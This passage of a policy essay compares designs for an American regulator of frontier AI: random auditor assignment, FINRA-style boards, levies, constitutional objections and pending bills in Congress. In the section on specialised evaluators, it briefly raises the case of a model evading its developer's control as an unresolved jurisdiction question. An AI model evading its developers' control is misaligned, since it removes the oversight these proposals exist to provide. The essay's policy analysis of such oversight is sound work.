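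AI evaluations would also need more frequent rechecks. At Gujarat's 20% recheck rate, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the checks were independent. For an evaluator who tested only five models a year, the chance that any would be rechecked falls to 67%, so a regulator would have to retest nearly every frontier model. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent firms. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can test frontier models.

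### Money and boards for an AI regulator

Proposals for an American self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI deal with the same conflict at the level of the whole organisation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares AI companies that pay their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency.

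One proposal would separate three functions and finance them differently. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that maintains AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would lead the evaluations.

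The reasoning is sound, because a biased definition of safety affects every later test, whereas a rival or an outside scientist can detect a flaw in a shared tool. The weak point is the reliance on neutral funding, which Congress could withhold. Many of the foundations that might replace Congress owe their wealth to technology companies. Neutral drafters would also need to learn from the companies how models behave, just as the biologists on the NIH committee needed specialists in infection.

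Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit to several years of funding and grant access to their models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement. Evaluators now need each company's permission for each release, so a company can withdraw access from an evaluator that embarrasses it. Combining funding and access in one agreement would make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly, although only a law could make withdrawal illegal.

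Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, relies more on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would also give independent governors a majority of two or three. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, making it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

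A new independent governor would need majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants people whom the companies respect. But on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate, so a critic of the industry would rarely get a seat. Industry had a similar power in the European expert group on AI, which decided by consensus. Letting the government supervisor fill the seat after a time limit would reduce the problem.

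Thomas proposes financing the SRO with a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits fixed by law. The levy would cover foreign models that run on American machines, and no developer could threaten to stop paying. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power and also develop AI models, and they could lobby Congress for a low limit.

Thomas would split the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and make the part that tests models before release the core of the government supervisor. Standards, international work and assessments of foreign rivals would stay in NIST. The people who test American models would then no longer have the task of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation. Both parts would remain in the Commerce Department, which Thomas describes as pro-industry. He accepts this because he expects any supervisor to follow the party in power,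 since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

If he is right, separation now achieves less than it did in 1974. A new agency would still have its own budget and staff, and no growth targets. But a president who wanted lenient rules could replace its leaders, as Hanson's dismissal from the NRC shows.

### Constitutional objections

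Thomas therefore seeks independence through a private board that the president cannot dismiss. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects to this feature. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has asked a court to find FINRA itself unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must take office through the president and, for senior posts, the Senate. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without such appointments. If the courts accepted this argument, an AI self-regulatory organization would need presidential appointees or would have to give up enforcement, and either choice would end its insulation from politics.

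The Cato Institute raises a different difficulty, the limits on how much power Congress may hand to private bodies. The more a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can do to an unwilling company, such as expelling it from membership as FINRA can, the more public supervision it needs. That supervision removes the speed that justified the SRO. Supervision in finance grew gradually. Congress left exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, then greatly expanded the SEC's control over their rules and discipline in 1975. Cato expects supervision of an all-purpose AI body to grow in the same way.

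Cato instead proposes chartering several specialised private evaluators. For instance, one for cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. A public agency would either decide whether to fine a company or block a model, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect. This would move much of the supervision from Commerce to agencies whose main concern is the danger in question.

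Competition among evaluators is a riskier part of the plan. Cato hopes competition will improve testing methods but recognises that developers may shop for an easy evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did. The plan's safeguards against this are the minimum standard, cross-audits and public performance measures. It is also unclear which agency would handle a model that evades its developer's control, or a danger that combines cyber and biological skills, which would fall to two agencies.

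*Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law as the central legal limit on self-regulation, since rivals who agree to delay a product may be forming a cartel. Thomas would ask Congress to exempt cooperation on safety. He suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the companies from antitrust suits.

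### The bills that would put the regulator in Commerce

Congress has mostly set aside the question of where an AI regulator should sit. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would establish CAISI in law and let the secretary of commerce choose its director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, followed in July with sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require developers to report hazards found by outside verifiers, and each violation could cost $1 million (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

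*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
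| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Depends on how independent the verifiers are |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who had published an outline two weeks earlier (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

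The structure of all three resembles Japan's before 2012, when the safety regulator was inside the ministry that promoted the industry. A commerce secretary who blocked a model would delay a product that the same department was promoting abroad. The secretary could also reassign the regulator's staff or cut its budget without explaining the decision to another agency.

A department that promotes an industry can still act severely against one of its companies, at least when security officials are worried. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, probably the harshest action any US agency had taken against an American AI model. But the department lifted the controls after informal negotiations, so inconsistency may be a more realistic concern than leniency.

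Leaving state laws in place is a useful protection because California could still enforce its own rules if the federal regulator became lenient. Japan had no second regulator with comparable powers. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from one of three listed causes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June.

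The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would avoid the problem of paid checkers, but they might start to identify with the companies they work in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, limits how long they can stay at one site. An AI regulator would need a similar rule. It would also need to ban evaluators from quickly taking jobs with the developer, because the salaries would be far higher than in nuclear power.

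### Matching the remedy to the failure

Breaking up an agency is the most expensive remedy, and it works on only some of these failures.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders trade safety for growth | A separate agency with its own staff and budget | Strong change in Japan, slow change at the NRC | Two sets of experts, and slower approvals |
| Checkers depend on the companies they check | An outside body assigns, pays and rechecks them | A randomised experiment in Gujarat | Higher fees, and a need for many competent auditors |
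| Companies define what counts as safe | Neutral money for specifications | No direct test | Public money, and less inside knowledge |
| Large members threaten to stop paying | A compulsory levy | FINRA's compulsory membership is the nearest precedent | Higher prices for all users of computing power |
| Industry members control decisions | A majority of independent governors | Mixed, since FINRA still missed the Stanford fraud | Less expertise, and a possible constitutional challenge |
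| Politicians want lenient rules | Published tests, and state laws as a backstop | Suggestive only | Conflicting rules, and some disclosure of secrets |

The Gujarat remedy best fits the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which rely on outside verifiers. Congress could have the regulator assign each verifier and pay it from a fund that developers pay into, without moving any office out of Commerce. The SAFE AI Act would gain more from a separate agency, because government staff would do the tests and the commerce secretary would decide on releases. Setting up an agency could easily add to the 18 months that most of the act's measures already need, so its sponsors could start the regulator in Commerce and set a date in the law for it to leave.

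The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies' minimum standards are due a month later. If both dates hold, each developer will have chosen its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor must check.
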